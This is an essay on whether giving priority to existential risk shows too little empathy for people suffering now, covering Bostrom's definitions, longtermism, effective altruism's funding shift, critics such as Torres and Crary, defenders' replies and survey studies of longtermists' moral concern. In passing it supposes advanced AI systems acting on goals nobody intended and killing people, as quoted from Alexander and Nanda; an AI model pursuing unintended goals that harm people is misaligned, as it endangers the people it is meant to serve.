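# The charge that worrying about existential risk shows too little empathy for people suffering now

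## What existential risk is, and why putting it first gives offence

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could become. Examples include an engineered virus that kills everyone and a world dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow, though billions of people might live on under it. Some philosophers, scientists and donors think that lowering these risks should come before most other good causes. Critics find this cold when so many people are suffering from poverty, disease and oppression now, and some add that the cause is politically suspect. A common reply is that a catastrophe on this scale would kill people alive today, including the poor and the ill.

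The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave the term its usual meaning. He sorted dangers by how many people they threaten and by whether the victims could recover, and gave plain examples:

| Who is at risk | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| One person | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| A group or country | A recession | Genocide |
| All of humanity | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

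Only the risks in the bottom right-hand cell are existential. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In the 2002 paper, that potential includes the chance to develop into "posthumanity", so a disaster that permanently closed off that path would count even if it left human beings alive and fairly comfortable.

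Extinction is a simpler idea, since it means that no human beings are left, but it is not the same as existential catastrophe either. Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out some day whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will not support life for ever. People fear extinction that comes too early.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide disaster, whether or not humanity would survive it. A pandemic that killed a third of the world's population would qualify, though the survivors could probably rebuild. Someone who thinks mainly of people alive today would see a plague that kills 99% of them as nearly as bad as one that kills them all. But someone who thinks of the generations that might follow could consider the loss of the last 1% worse than the loss of the other 99%, because nobody would be left to have descendants.

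Bostrom's own phrasing gave critics something to quote. He classed a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years as "endurable", along with damage to the ozone layer, because humanity could eventually recover from them. He added that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, and that such events could be terminal for persecuted groups. He was less careful when he turned to disasters such as Chernobyl, the Black Death, the two world wars and AIDS. He granted that they were tragic for the people they struck, but wrote that from the perspective of humankind as a whole even the worst were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He thought they had not significantly changed the total of human suffering or happiness.

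*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, makes a scholarly version of the complaint. It argues that Bostrom set the bar needlessly high and so put mass suffering short of extinction in a lesser class. This seems too strong a charge against the definition alone. Whether humanity could recover from a disaster is a separate question from how bad it was for the people in it, and a doctor who separates fatal injuries from the rest has not belittled a broken back. The remark about ripples is harder to excuse, because it is a judgement about how much those deaths matter. The definition also becomes hurtful once somebody adds that the bottom right-hand cell should get the money first. That step needs a moral argument, and the best-known one depends on counting people who do not exist yet.

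### Future people and the person-affecting view

Longtermism is the view that protecting future generations should be a key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism makes it *the* key priority. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Longtermism* page gives very similar definitions, which differ only in "a" and "the", but the two views can lead to very different choices. A country that pays to bury nuclear waste where it will poison nobody in five thousand years acts in the spirit of the weaker view. Strong longtermism could lead a donor to stop buying mosquito nets and give everything to asteroid detection, because most of the people who will ever live are still to come.

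The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill proposed the word in October 2017 and gave it the strong meaning. In a forum post called *‘Longtermism’*, he explained why he had since moved to the weaker one. He guessed that most people would find the weaker claim attractive and expected the strong one to meet a lot of resistance. He pointed out that environmentalists claim that the environment matters, not that it always matters most.

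A calculation by Greaves and MacAskill shows where the strong view can lead. According to Elliott Thornley's *Summary* of their paper *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, they argue that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future people is at least 10^24. They then borrow an estimate that spending $1.2 billion to find the remaining large asteroids would cut the chance of extinction in the next hundred years by one in 300 billion. Multiplying the two gives about 3.3 trillion lives, or roughly 300,000 lives for every $100 spent. The best charities working on present problems save about 0.025 lives per $100, or one life for $4,000.

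Nearly all of those 300,000 people have not been born yet. Parents whose child is dying of malaria for lack of $4,000 might understandably find the comparison monstrous. Greaves and MacAskill themselves consider the reliance on tiny probabilities of enormous gains one of the most pressing objections to their view, but they tentatively conclude that their case survives it.

One way to resist the calculation is to deny that it is a loss when people are never born. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. If a couple decide not to have a child, they deprive nobody, even if the child would have been happy. Thornley writes that people who hold this view care about "making lives good but not about making good lives". They can still regard the deaths of everyone now alive as just as terrible, but they don't think extinction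 is made worse by the absence of later generations. Almost all of the 300,000 lives per $100 therefore drop out of the calculation.

### How a movement against poverty came to fund work on catastrophes

These arguments might have stayed academic without effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its members became known for giving where their money would save the most lives, rather than to the most touching appeal. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) cites an estimate by GiveWell, an organisation that assesses charities, that $5,000 given to the Malaria Consortium could save a life. The article traces the movement's moral force to the philosopher Peter Singer's essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", which MacAskill read at eighteen. Singer argued that a person's distance from us does not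 weaken our duty to help.

The movement's question is not limited to poverty, however. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) opens with a list of problems that includes over 750 million people living on less than $1.90 a day, some 6 million children dying each year of easily preventable causes, and more than 3,000 nuclear warheads on high alert. Anyone who asks which of these problems an extra donation would do most to relieve has to compare them, and the answer may not be poverty.

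Singer's reasoning about distance in space also extends easily to distance in time, which makes the huge number of possible future people morally important. On a practical level, an extra researcher might achieve a good deal, because few people were working to prevent engineered pandemics or to keep advanced AI systems from acting on goals that nobody intended. People could accept all this and still care about malaria, but malaria now had to compete with these other causes.

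The competition became visible as the movement grew rich. Alice Crary's *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile account, describes a modest Oxford enterprise concerned with global poverty and factory farming that grew into a network directing over $400 million a year and gave rise to longtermism. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) reported on the movement's shift towards the far future and on its first candidate for political office, who lost a Democratic primary that year. In August 2022 MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future* to heavy press coverage, as The Conversation's *Longtermism* recounts. That November, the company of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's main financial backers, collapsed. He had pledged his cryptocurrency fortune to causes such as pandemic preparedness and AI safety, according to The New Republic's *What Happened to Effective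 Altruism?*, which then asks how the movement had strayed so far.

"Strayed" implies that effective altruists left an earlier commitment. People don't accuse astronomers who look for asteroids of neglecting malaria patients, but effective altruists had made their name by telling comfortable people that they ought to prevent a death if they could do so cheaply. Some of them then argued publicly, with numbers, that preventing a catastrophe that might never happen should come before helping a child who was certainly ill. To many onlookers, this looked like a betrayal of the people they had started out to help.

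### Alexander's proposal to change the words

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger whom many effective altruists read, thought vocabulary was part of the trouble. On 6 April 2022, before the scandal, he published *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"* (2022) on the movement's online forum. Talk of the long term was spreading. The Long-Term Future Fund had the phrase in its name, Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund promised to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and MacAskill's book was on its way. Alexander found longtermism interesting as philosophy, but he thought it rarely helped as a label for practical work and might do harm.

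His main example was AI. In a report, the researcher Ajeya Cotra had put the chance of "transformative" AI, meaning systems that would profoundly change the world, at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052. Alexander wrote that if such a system had the wrong goals, it might kill "you and everyone you know". That is a present danger to anyone under about fifty. Yet effective altruists kept opening the conversation by asking people whether they valued their descendants in the year 30,000 as much as themselves. He said the same of pandemics and nuclear war, where longtermists typically funded projects to prevent a disaster in the next 10 to 30 years.

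Alexander granted that the two outlooks can lead to different priorities. A longtermist might pay to raise economic growth by a hundredth of a percent a year, because the gain compounds over centuries, or might try to gradually improve a civilisation's values. But he thought such cases rarely affected what anyone did, and he offered a rough calculation in support.

So for audiences outside philosophy he preferred to argue for work on these risks by saying that they may kill people alive today, with no appeal to future generations. This can be called the existential-risk framing. Listeners hear about an urgent problem without first having to accept a disputed moral theory, and they are left to object to whether the danger is really so high, which is the objection he wanted to discuss. He also wrote that the framing "forestalls attacks about how it's non-empathetic or politically incorrect"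 to give lower priority to various groups of people who are suffering now.

He did not argue for that sentence any further. It is a remark about persuasion, which is the subject of the post, and a speaker can often forestall an objection without answering it by leaving out the premise that provokes it. Alexander was open about this. He wrote that philosophers who really are moved by the far future should say so, whatever the effect on public relations.

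Others had made Alexander's main point before him. Neel Nanda (2022) made much the same case in *Post 45* of his blog on 11 February, and Alexander apologised for "accidentally plagiarizing him" when a reader pointed this out. Nanda based his whole argument on two estimates: at least a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction within his lifetime, and at least a 0.1% chance that a biological disaster does. He argued that anyone who accepts either figure has reason enough to work on the problem and can leave contested moral philosophy aside. Nanda himself worked full-time on AI safety, though he had some sympathy for person-affecting views, put people now alive ahead of the distant future, and did not really think of himself as a longtermist.

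Nanda also named global poverty among the rival priorities he found justifiable, and he conceded that the longtermist premises may matter much more for someone who rejects his percentages. Even so, a reader of the forum version, *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”*, objected that such a pitch left many effective altruists "out in the cold".

Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had made the argument earlier still, in an October 2021 podcast interview, *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work*. He held that reducing existential risk is worth the money, judged by what US government agencies already spend to save a citizen's life. Shulman and Thornley later developed the point for public policy in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They added that the longtermist argument goes too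 far for a democracy to use, because it would have humanity reduce the risk even if the present generation had to make extreme sacrifices. MacAskill had allowed, in the post about his new word, that a person could care a lot about existential risk for the present generation's sake alone, provided that the risk is high and people can do much to lower it.

Whether Alexander was right about the attacks depends on several questions that his sentence combines. One is whether people who put existential risk first care less about those suffering now, a psychological question that evidence can help answer. Another is arithmetical, because the reply works only if the sums still support it when they count only people already alive. Talk of extinction may also divert attention or money from present suffering. If it does, someone must decide who has the stronger claim, a person who is ill today or a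 person who might die in a catastrophe that may never come. The political accusation needs separate consideration, because people can mean well and still serve the powerful. If part of the criticism survives all this, the last question is whether different wording could deflect it.

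## Working out which accusation is being made

A nurse has given a tenth of her salary to malaria charities for years. When she switches to a group that tries to prevent engineered pandemics, a friend tells her that she has stopped caring about the poor. He might mean that she no longer feels much when she thinks of a sick child, which is an accusation about her character. He might accept that she feels as much as ever but think she ranks the child too low, which is a criticism of her priorities. He might be worried about her effect on others, because people who hear her talk about pandemics cancel their own malaria donations. Or he might be making the political complaint that she has taken up a cause that suits the rich and powerful, whatever she intends.

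Any of these accusations can be true without the others. The nurse might cry over the child and still have the wrong priorities, and a man who feels nothing for anybody might have the right ones. Her conversation could cost the malaria charities money even if there is nothing wrong with her feelings or her priorities.

The accusations also require different evidence. Researchers can measure what people feel and trace where money goes, but they can't use a survey to settle whether a child with malaria has a stronger claim on the nurse than someone who may die in a pandemic in 2045. That is a moral question, although the answer depends partly on facts, such as how likely the pandemic is and how much her money would reduce the risk.

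### How critics run the accusations together

The journalist Dylan Matthews attended an effective altruism conference at Google's offices and wrote about it in Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). He credited the movement with saving lives and taking the suffering of farm animals seriously, but he thought it was turning from global poverty towards computer science research meant to prevent an AI catastrophe. Several people at the conference told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. Matthews wrote that the movement was increasingly obsessed with ideas that reflected its members' "class position and interests", "rather than a desire to help actual people".

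The remark about a rounding error is about priorities. An accountant who rounds off $400 in a budget of billions would still be upset to lose $400 of her own. Matthews's phrase about a missing desire to help is about character, and "class position" makes the complaint political as well. The attendees' remark supports neither of these charges, since they were telling him, rather tactlessly, the result of a calculation.

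The blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021) reprints the answer Matthews says he often got when he questioned the sum. People told him that even a minute chance of reducing the risk from AI "still trumps global poverty", because 10^52 people might exist in the future. Matthews objected that you could defend almost anything this way. Suppose a wizard says that humanity will die out unless you give him $10 to cast a spell. If you think there is a 0.00000000000000001% chance that he is telling the truth, the same reasoning obliges you to pay. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, and it is a serious objection to the ranking, however much empathy the attendees felt for people suffering now.

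Matthews was a worried sympathiser. In his 2022 article *How effective altruism went from a niche movement*, he called effective altruism "more powerful and more idiosyncratic" than the movement he had met in 2013, and admitted that he found it hard to write about dispassionately. By contrast, the two critics now quoted most often on this subject wanted readers to reject longtermism altogether.

One of them, Émile Torres, had been a visiting scholar at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research group in Cambridge. In 2021 Torres published *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* in *Current Affairs*. In it, Torres asks readers to imagine choosing between lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty and benefiting 0.00000000001% of the 10^23 people who might live if humanity settled the surrounding galaxies. That percentage comes to 10 billion people,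 so Torres argues that longtermists must choose them over the poor.

Up to this point Torres is criticising priorities. Torres then says that longtermists "trivialize past atrocities" and give themselves a "moral excuse" to dismiss or minimise future ones. "Trivialize" could mean that they think an atrocity is smaller than the loss of the whole future, or that they don't take it seriously at all. Torres's example supports only the first meaning, but much of the article's anger comes from the second.

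The philosopher Alice Crary's article "The toxic ideology of longtermism" (*Radical Philosophy*, 2023) has a similar ambiguity. She calls longtermists "shockingly dismissive" of hazards short of extinction, even those that may soon kill huge numbers of people. Her main example is climate change. She objects that MacAskill and Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, ask whether global heating will wipe humanity out or "only" kill billions, and then treat it as less pressing than AI and engineered pathogens. She points out that people are already dying from climate change and that the harm falls mostly on groups with a long history of being wronged.

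Crary calls the attitude "theory-induced callousness", which is a more interesting charge than plain callousness. On this account, Ord and MacAskill may have started out as kind as anybody and then become callous by reasoning in a certain way. Psychologists could test this causal claim. Crary supports it with the ranking itself and with a tone she finds chilling, as when MacAskill offers his "best guess" that some people would survive fifteen degrees of warming. But a chilling tone is weak evidence of callousness, because people who estimate deaths for a living, such as epidemiologists, often write that way.

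### The passages behind the charge

Torres relies heavily on quotations, and other critics have used some of the same lines. In the most notorious, from 2002, Bostrom called the worst disasters in history "mere ripples". He was explaining why people are badly prepared for existential risks. Dangerous animals, poisonous foods, earthquakes and plagues have killed people many times, and survivors have learned by trial and error how to cope with them, but nobody could learn from human extinction that way.

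For this argument Bostrom needed to say only that humanity had survived all its earlier disasters. He also claimed, without giving figures, that they had made no significant difference to the total of human suffering or happiness, which is a strange thing to say of two world wars and the Black Death. Torres quotes the line about ripples accurately but leaves out Bostrom's warning, in the same paper, that an endurable disaster might still be extremely horrible. A fair critic would have mentioned the warning, though it doesn't justify the claim about the total.

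Bostrom later dropped that claim. In a 2006 article on the website of IEET, an emerging-technology think tank, he still compared past disasters to ripples, but wrote only that they had "not determined the long-term fate of our species", which is plainly true. In another paper, which Torres also quotes, he described a collapse of civilisation from which humanity might recover as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". That joke probably made him sound colder than any of his calculations did.

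In the corresponding passage, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) replaced the ripple metaphor with a graph of world population over the previous century. Bostrom called the 1918 flu pandemic, the two world wars and the Holocaust horrible, and observed correctly that they "scarcely register" on the graph. He argued that readers should not try to picture an existential catastrophe as something a little worse than the Holocaust, because the main loss would be the whole of the future.

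Still, a population graph is a poor guide to how bad a massacre was. The line kept rising because births outnumbered deaths, but a baby born in Brazil in 1943 did nothing for a family murdered in Poland. On a person-affecting view, the births don't make up for the deaths at all. Critics who dislike the comparison therefore have a philosophical reason as well as an emotional one.

The line about "feel-good projects" comes from the same paper, in which Bostrom proposed a rule he called maxipok. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb for people acting from an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole. He said it was not absolutely valid, because preventing existential catastrophe is clearly not the only moral end. A father who spends his evening with a sick daughter instead of reading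 about pandemics does not break the rule. Bostrom then wrote that unrestricted altruism is too rare for us to "fritter it away on a plethora of feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy".

Torres takes these projects to include saving people in poor countries from the effects of climate change, and every other charitable cause unrelated to existential risk. Bostrom does not name any cause, but it is hard to see how he could exclude poverty relief. A few lines earlier, he wrote that one might argue that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain, and no malaria charity saves close to that many.

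Torres misstates what Bostrom was afraid of wasting. The Current Affairs article says it was the limited resources for reducing existential risk, but Bostrom wrote of "unrestricted altruism", meaning generosity not yet tied to any cause, so his original claim is broader. Torres reports that even Singer, who inspired many effective altruists, found this "harsh language". "Feel-good" is also an accusation about character. It suggests that people give to the poor for the warm glow, which Bostrom does nothing to show, and it is an odd thing to say of donors who choose a malaria charity from a table of costs per life saved.

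### Ignoring the first hundred years

The remaining passage comes from the 2019 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, whose asteroid calculation appeared earlier. Greaves and MacAskill describe a philanthropist named Shivani who has $10,000, wants to improve the world as much as possible, and will consider any project. They divide the consequences of her choice into those in the near future, say the next 100 years, and those after that.

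Suppose one project is better than another by an average of ΔS a year over the next t years, and by ΔL a year from then until some distant end point T. The total difference in value is then

t × ΔS + (T − t) × ΔL.

Greaves and MacAskill assume a 1% chance that civilisation lasts for another billion years. That alone makes the expected length of the future at least ten million years, or 100,000 times as long as the next century. So Shivani's best project for the far future does more expected good in total than her best project for the present if it does more than one 100,000th as much good per year.

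For this reason, Greaves and MacAskill wrote that when evaluating actions "we can in the first instance often simply ignore" the effects of the first 100 or even 1,000 years, and that those effects act as "little more than tie-breakers". They made much the same claim in their paper's abstract, which is reproduced in a forum commentary, *Thoughts on "The Case for Strong Longtermism" (Greaves & MacAskill)*.

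In the critique *Against longtermism*, Vaden Masrani took the paper to say that people should simply ignore what their actions do over the next 100 to 1,000 years, which overstates its claim. "In the first instance" means that Shivani first shortlists the projects that are best for the far future, then looks at their nearer effects to choose between them. "Often" leaves room for exceptions. The passage doesn't imply that she may do serious harm now as long as the damage is undone within a thousand years.

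Masrani and Torres are right about the ranking, however. A malaria charity that does a great deal of good this century but makes little predictable difference afterwards will not get onto Shivani's shortlist. Its good effects will therefore never break a tie, and a mother in Malawi would find that hard to distinguish from being ignored.

Greaves and MacAskill restated the thesis more carefully in the 2021 revision of *The case for strong longtermism*. In the opening sections, they replaced the language about ignoring a century of effects with the claim that people can pick out the options close to the best by looking only at far-future effects "in the first instance". The 2019 thesis covered "a wide class" of decisions, while the new one covers the most important decisions that people face today, such as how a society spends its money or which career a person chooses. They also say that their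 claims are only comparative, and that near-future benefits are not "small in any absolute sense".

Greaves and MacAskill have also changed their argument to compare the best that people could do for the present with the best they could do for the far future "without net near-future harm". They add this restriction, which they call innocuous, to make a proof work. They do not present it as a moral limit on what anybody may do for the future, though a sympathetic reader could easily mistake it for a promise to protect people now alive.

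Torres uses the present tense when quoting the old sentence about ignoring effects, and elsewhere in the article takes figures from the 2021 paper. Torres should have told readers that Greaves and MacAskill had changed the wording. But the change makes little difference to the priority of poverty relief. Both versions say that adopting strong longtermism would change much of what society prioritises.

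Torres's argument is weaker when it moves from saving people to sacrificing them. Bostrom calculated that a minute reduction in existential risk could be worth more than a billion lives. According to Torres, it would then be right "to sacrifice billions of living human beings" for such a reduction. Bostrom was comparing two ways of doing good. A lifeboat crew that rescues twenty people from one ship while three drown near another has not killed the three. Someone who thinks that only outcomes matter may find it hard to explain why killing them would be worse than letting them drown. But soon after the calculation, Bostrom said that there are other moral ends, and a critic can't infer from the calculation alone that he endorses killing.

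### What the defenders answer

Defenders most often reply that people can judge one problem to be bigger than another without being indifferent to the smaller one. People who turn from malaria to pandemics, they say, still think malaria matters as much as it ever did, but have come to believe that pandemics matter more. Similarly, an ambulance dispatcher who sends her only ambulance to a bus crash still cares about the old man with a broken hip.

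This is a good answer to the accusation about character but a weaker one to the accusation about priorities, because the old man's family might agree that the dispatcher is kind and still think she chose wrongly. They would have more reason to think so if the bus had not crashed yet and she was holding the ambulance back in case it did. And if her calculation comes out the same way every night, the old man never gets an ambulance, even though she feels sorry for him.

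Crary would not accept the dispatcher's calculation. She thinks it is a mistake to add up well-being as if from a viewpoint outside the world, because people can't understand a wrong such as racist violence without knowing its history and who profits from it. She objects to the comparison itself, so a defender can't answer her by saying it was made without contempt. Her position may be too demanding, since a health ministry with a fixed budget has to compare somehow, but the disagreement is about method rather than how kind anyone is.

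Sebastian Farquhar and Michelle Hutchinson, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, answered Matthews within weeks. In *Effective Altruism is a Big Tent*, they wrote that "dismissing the suffering of those living in poverty is not defensible". They said that a minority of effective altruists focused on AI, and that several of the movement's best-known organisations, including GiveWell, worked mainly on the developing world. They also argued that fighting poverty should appeal to people who care mostly about the long term, because healthier people become better educated and more productive, and this lowers the risk of conflict.

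The facts about the minority were a fair correction in 2015, when Matthews risked judging a whole movement by the people he had talked to at one conference. The argument about productivity is less satisfying, because most people who pay for a child's medicine don't do it to raise economic growth. It also doesn't answer the attendees' calculation, since poverty relief could be useful to the future and still be thousands of times less useful than something else.

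Matthews complained that the probabilities were made up. Nobody could say whether a $1,000 donation lowered the chance of disaster by a small amount or by an amount many trillions of times smaller, yet the argument depended on which it was. In Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), Alexander replied that people worried about AI did not depend on tiny probabilities and did not use them very often. He also calculated that Matthews's lower figure, about 10^-66, was smaller than the chance of an absurd series of events involving a tornado, a meteorite, a terrorist bomb, a tied presidential election and two lottery wins.

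That rules out 10^-66 but doesn't establish the right number, and a donation could easily be a poor use of money at far better odds. Alexander's stronger point was about priorities. Matthews cared a great deal about farm animals, and a critic could just as well ask him how he could worry about chickens while millions of families were struggling on the minimum wage. Anyone who puts one cause first can expect this complaint from people who favour another, so the complaint alone isn't enough to show that the ranking is wrong.

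The most detailed reply to Torres, Haydn Belfield's *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2021, before the Current Affairs article, and concerned an earlier short book by Torres. Belfield agreed that many of the criticisms of Bostrom were sound. He wrote that Bostrom had some unusual ethical views and, in his early work, was perhaps too fond of the contrarian claim that his argument held even on very conservative assumptions.

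But Belfield argued that newer longtermists had restated the case in ways that avoided these criticisms. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, and Belfield thought that good policies, such as strong arms control, might reduce the risk by 1 to 10%. With numbers like these, the case doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny probability by an astronomical population. He added that people can reach longtermism without adding up everyone's well-being, for example from a sense of obligation to past generations.

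This works well for Ord but less well for Greaves and MacAskill, whom Belfield also lists among the newer authors. In their revised paper, published that June, they kept the asteroid estimate, with its one chance in 300 billion. They also still said that reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point could be worth a million lives. In some places, Bostrom's successors differed from him less than Belfield suggested.

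Belfield also slips in answering the charge that longtermists neglect the extremely poor. He wrote that Torres gave too little weight to how far longtermists "recognise this as a moral dilemma and feel very conflicted", and said that most of them had begun by wanting to end extreme poverty or factory farming. This may well be true, and it would be a reasonable reply to someone who called them heartless, but Torres was complaining about where the money should go. If a council closes a children's ward to pay for a flood barrier, parents won't accept the councillors' distress as a reason. They will ask how likely the flood is and how many children the ward treats. Belfield did add that time and resources are limited and that people have to choose, which at least begins to answer the complaint about priorities.

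### Not every advocate is a strong longtermist

Critics make a different mistake when they treat everybody who works on existential risk as a follower of Greaves and MacAskill. Crary notes that longtermists regard threats to humanity's survival as "a moral priority, if not *the* moral priority". She then charges longtermists in general with letting the number of future people outweigh present problems, which fits those who consider these threats *the* priority much better than those who consider them *a* priority. Some people who put existential risk first, such as Nanda, who argued from dangers within his own lifetime, are in neither group.

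Alexander is another awkward case. In 2015 he wrote that he was very interested in existential risk but gave less than a third of his donations to charities working on it. He said he couldn't justify the limit and called it a "sanity-preserving exception". He respected both people who gave more and people who gave less. His giving may be open to other criticisms, but he did not follow a formula and send everything to the distant future.

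Defenders can misuse the same distinction. If someone objects to the line about ignoring a century of effects, replying that Nanda doesn't believe it doesn't answer them. Greaves and MacAskill did defend strong longtermism, and people who were persuaded by it have to justify its ranking. Critics should say whose view they are attacking, and defenders should then defend that view or give it up.

### Sorting one of Torres's sentences

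A single sentence can contain all four accusations. Torres says that longtermism is popular with wealthy people in the West because they hear from it "exactly what they want to hear". They hear that they are "ethically excused from worrying too much" about global poverty and climate change short of a runaway disaster, and that each of them is "a morally better person" for attending to larger risks instead.

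| What Torres states or implies | Accusation | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Rich people like the view because it suits them | Politics | Records of who funds the work and who gains from it, and whether the funders also support measures that cost them money or power |
| The view wrongly excuses people from worrying much about poverty | Priorities | A moral argument about whose claim is stronger, with estimates of how likely the catastrophes are and how cheaply people can prevent them |
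| People who accept the excuse then do less about poverty | Effects | Donations and attitudes before and after people meet the argument, compared with those of similar people who never met it |
| They wanted an excuse, and a reason to feel superior | Character | Tests of empathy, and records of what people give away, among those who hold the view and those who do not |

Torres has evidence for part of the accusation in the second row, since the quotations show that some longtermists rank poverty relief very low. Showing that they are wrong to do so would take a further argument. For the first row, Torres can point to wealthy supporters such as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, but a wealthy person can have good reasons for a convenient belief. In the sentence, Torres assumes the accusations in the other two rows. Of these, the accusation about character is easier to test, because researchers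 can find people who put the future first, ask them about the poor, and see what they do with their money.

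## Checking whether people who put the future first care less about the present

*Caring for present and future generations alike* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) tested whether people with longtermist beliefs care less than others about people alive today, as critics charge. The three psychologists ran five new studies and reanalysed data from an older one, with 4,032 participants in all. They preregistered the new studies, putting their hypotheses and methods on public record before collecting any data.

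Participants answered two questionnaires. One, the Longtermism Beliefs Scale, has seven statements about protecting future generations and about whether people today can make any difference to them. Participants rated their agreement with each statement from 0 to 100, once for each of four dates (1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million years from now). Syropoulos and colleagues classed people as longtermists if they averaged at least 75 for the nearest date and no lower for the later ones. About a quarter of participants did. Most of them had probably never heard of the longtermist movement, so "high scorers" is a safer name.

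The second questionnaire, the Moral Expansiveness Scale, measures how widely people extend their moral concern. Participants sort 30 people, animals and things into an inner circle (worth 3 points), an outer circle (2), the fringes (1) or outside the boundary (0). The list includes relatives, ten kinds of people whom participants may regard as outsiders, and ten entries from nature. A shorter version includes a murderer, a fish and somebody with different religious beliefs. Syropoulos and colleagues added people who will live 100 to 100,000 years from now, but did not count them in the total score for concern about the present.

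If high scorers cared less about the present, they should have moved today's outsiders away from the centre. In the first study, with 693 participants, they moved them closer:

| Average score, from 0 to 3 | High scorers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders alive today | 1.74 | 1.53 |
| Animals and nature today | 1.74 | 1.51 |
| A person 100 years from now | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| A person 1,000 years from now | 1.46 | 0.94 |
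| A person 10,000 years from now | 1.33 | 0.68 |
| A person 100,000 years from now | 1.35 | 0.59 |

Even the high scorers gave outsiders alive today more regard than people in the distant future.

Psychologists often express such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. Across all six studies, d was 0.37 for regard for the present and 0.77 for regard for the future. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.37 means that a randomly chosen high scorer shows more regard for the present than a randomly chosen other participant about 60% of the time. This modest difference counts against the claim that high scorers care less about the present.

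The results also varied. One study of 521 people found a gap in overall regard for the present of 0.12, which could easily be chance. A repeat with 1,166 people found a gap of 0.48. Syropoulos and colleagues suggest that the first sample was too small. That may partly explain the difference, but it is larger than chance would normally produce. Even in the first study, high scorers rated Muslims, Mexican immigrants and members of ISIS as more fully human than other participants did (86 against 80 out of 100).

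A strong longtermist could give the same answers as the high scorers. Participants place one future person at a time, whereas Greaves and MacAskill prioritize the far future because it may contain so many people. Someone who shares their view could place a child with malaria and a child born in the year 3000 in the same circle and still prefer to fund asteroid detection. This makes the scale a better test of character, since it measures how much someone cares about a person regardless of how many people are at stake. But for the same reason, defenders can't use the result to answer the complaint about priorities.

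Syropoulos and colleagues also circulated a draft with the running title "Moral rights of present and future people". It covers the same studies, so it adds no further evidence.

### Whether they feel anything

The critics complained about a lack of empathy, which means feeling distress or concern at someone's suffering. Regard is not quite the same, because a person can put refugees in their inner circle on principle without feeling anything for them.

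The main paper contains little evidence about feeling. High scorers reported slightly more effort to see things from other people's point of view (d = 0.24), for example when they were upset with someone. In a separate article, Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) summarise earlier findings that longtermists express more empathy towards socially distant people and more willingness to help them.

Personality tests are another way to look for callousness. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the personality of (exceptional) intergenerational concern*, gave such tests to 4,787 people. High scorers on the Longtermism Beliefs Scale were more agreeable than other participants, by 0.44 in one study and 0.23 in another. They also scored lower on sadism and psychopathy. The largest gap, 0.53, was for meanness, which the researchers measured with statements such as "I enjoy pushing people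 around sometimes". If longtermist beliefs appealed especially to callous people, we would expect the opposite results.

The last study in the series, with 973 participants, gives the critics some support. Syropoulos and colleagues identified longtermists in five ways. People who accepted the label after reading a short summary of the philosophy scored higher on narcissism than those who refused it (d = 0.34). So did people who gave part of a $10 bonus to a fund for longtermist work (d = 0.28). Syropoulos and colleagues took this as a sign of virtue signalling, which fits Torres's suspicion that longtermism gives people a reason to feel superior.

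This is weak support, however. About 45% of participants accepted the label and 56% gave money, so neither group was a committed minority. Both groups were also more agreeable than the rest. The researchers didn't offer a malaria charity for comparison, and they cite earlier work that links narcissism with helpful behaviour in general, so donors to a malaria charity might have been just as narcissistic. The 25 people who met all five criteria scored much lower for sadism (0.89) and no higher for narcissism, but they are too few to rely on.

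A more serious difficulty is that participants described themselves. A wish to look good could produce the entire pattern. People who want to seem kind will say that they care about the year 3000 and about refugees, and that they never push anyone around. Some people also tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire, which would make them look both longtermist and generous. This tendency can't be the whole explanation, because high scorers agreed less than others with the nasty statements.

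Crary and Torres are also worried about a different group from the high scorers. Their concern is with philosophers and donors who influence where large sums go, while the high scorers are a quarter of the people who answer online surveys. Syropoulos and colleagues acknowledge this in the main paper and call for a repeat with members of the longtermist community. The closest evidence they cite comes from Wilks and colleagues, who studied people who had pledged at least 10% of their income to charities that effective altruists endorse. These donors often had wider moral circles than other people, and effective altruists in that research felt more empathy than a comparison group. This is reassuring about the movement as a whole, but many effective altruists are not longtermists, and the most empathetic might be those who kept focusing on fighting malaria.

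### When concern has to be shared out

Participants in these studies could place a stranger in the inner circle without removing anyone else, so being generous required no sacrifice. Syropoulos and colleagues accept that high scorers might still put the future first if they had to choose.

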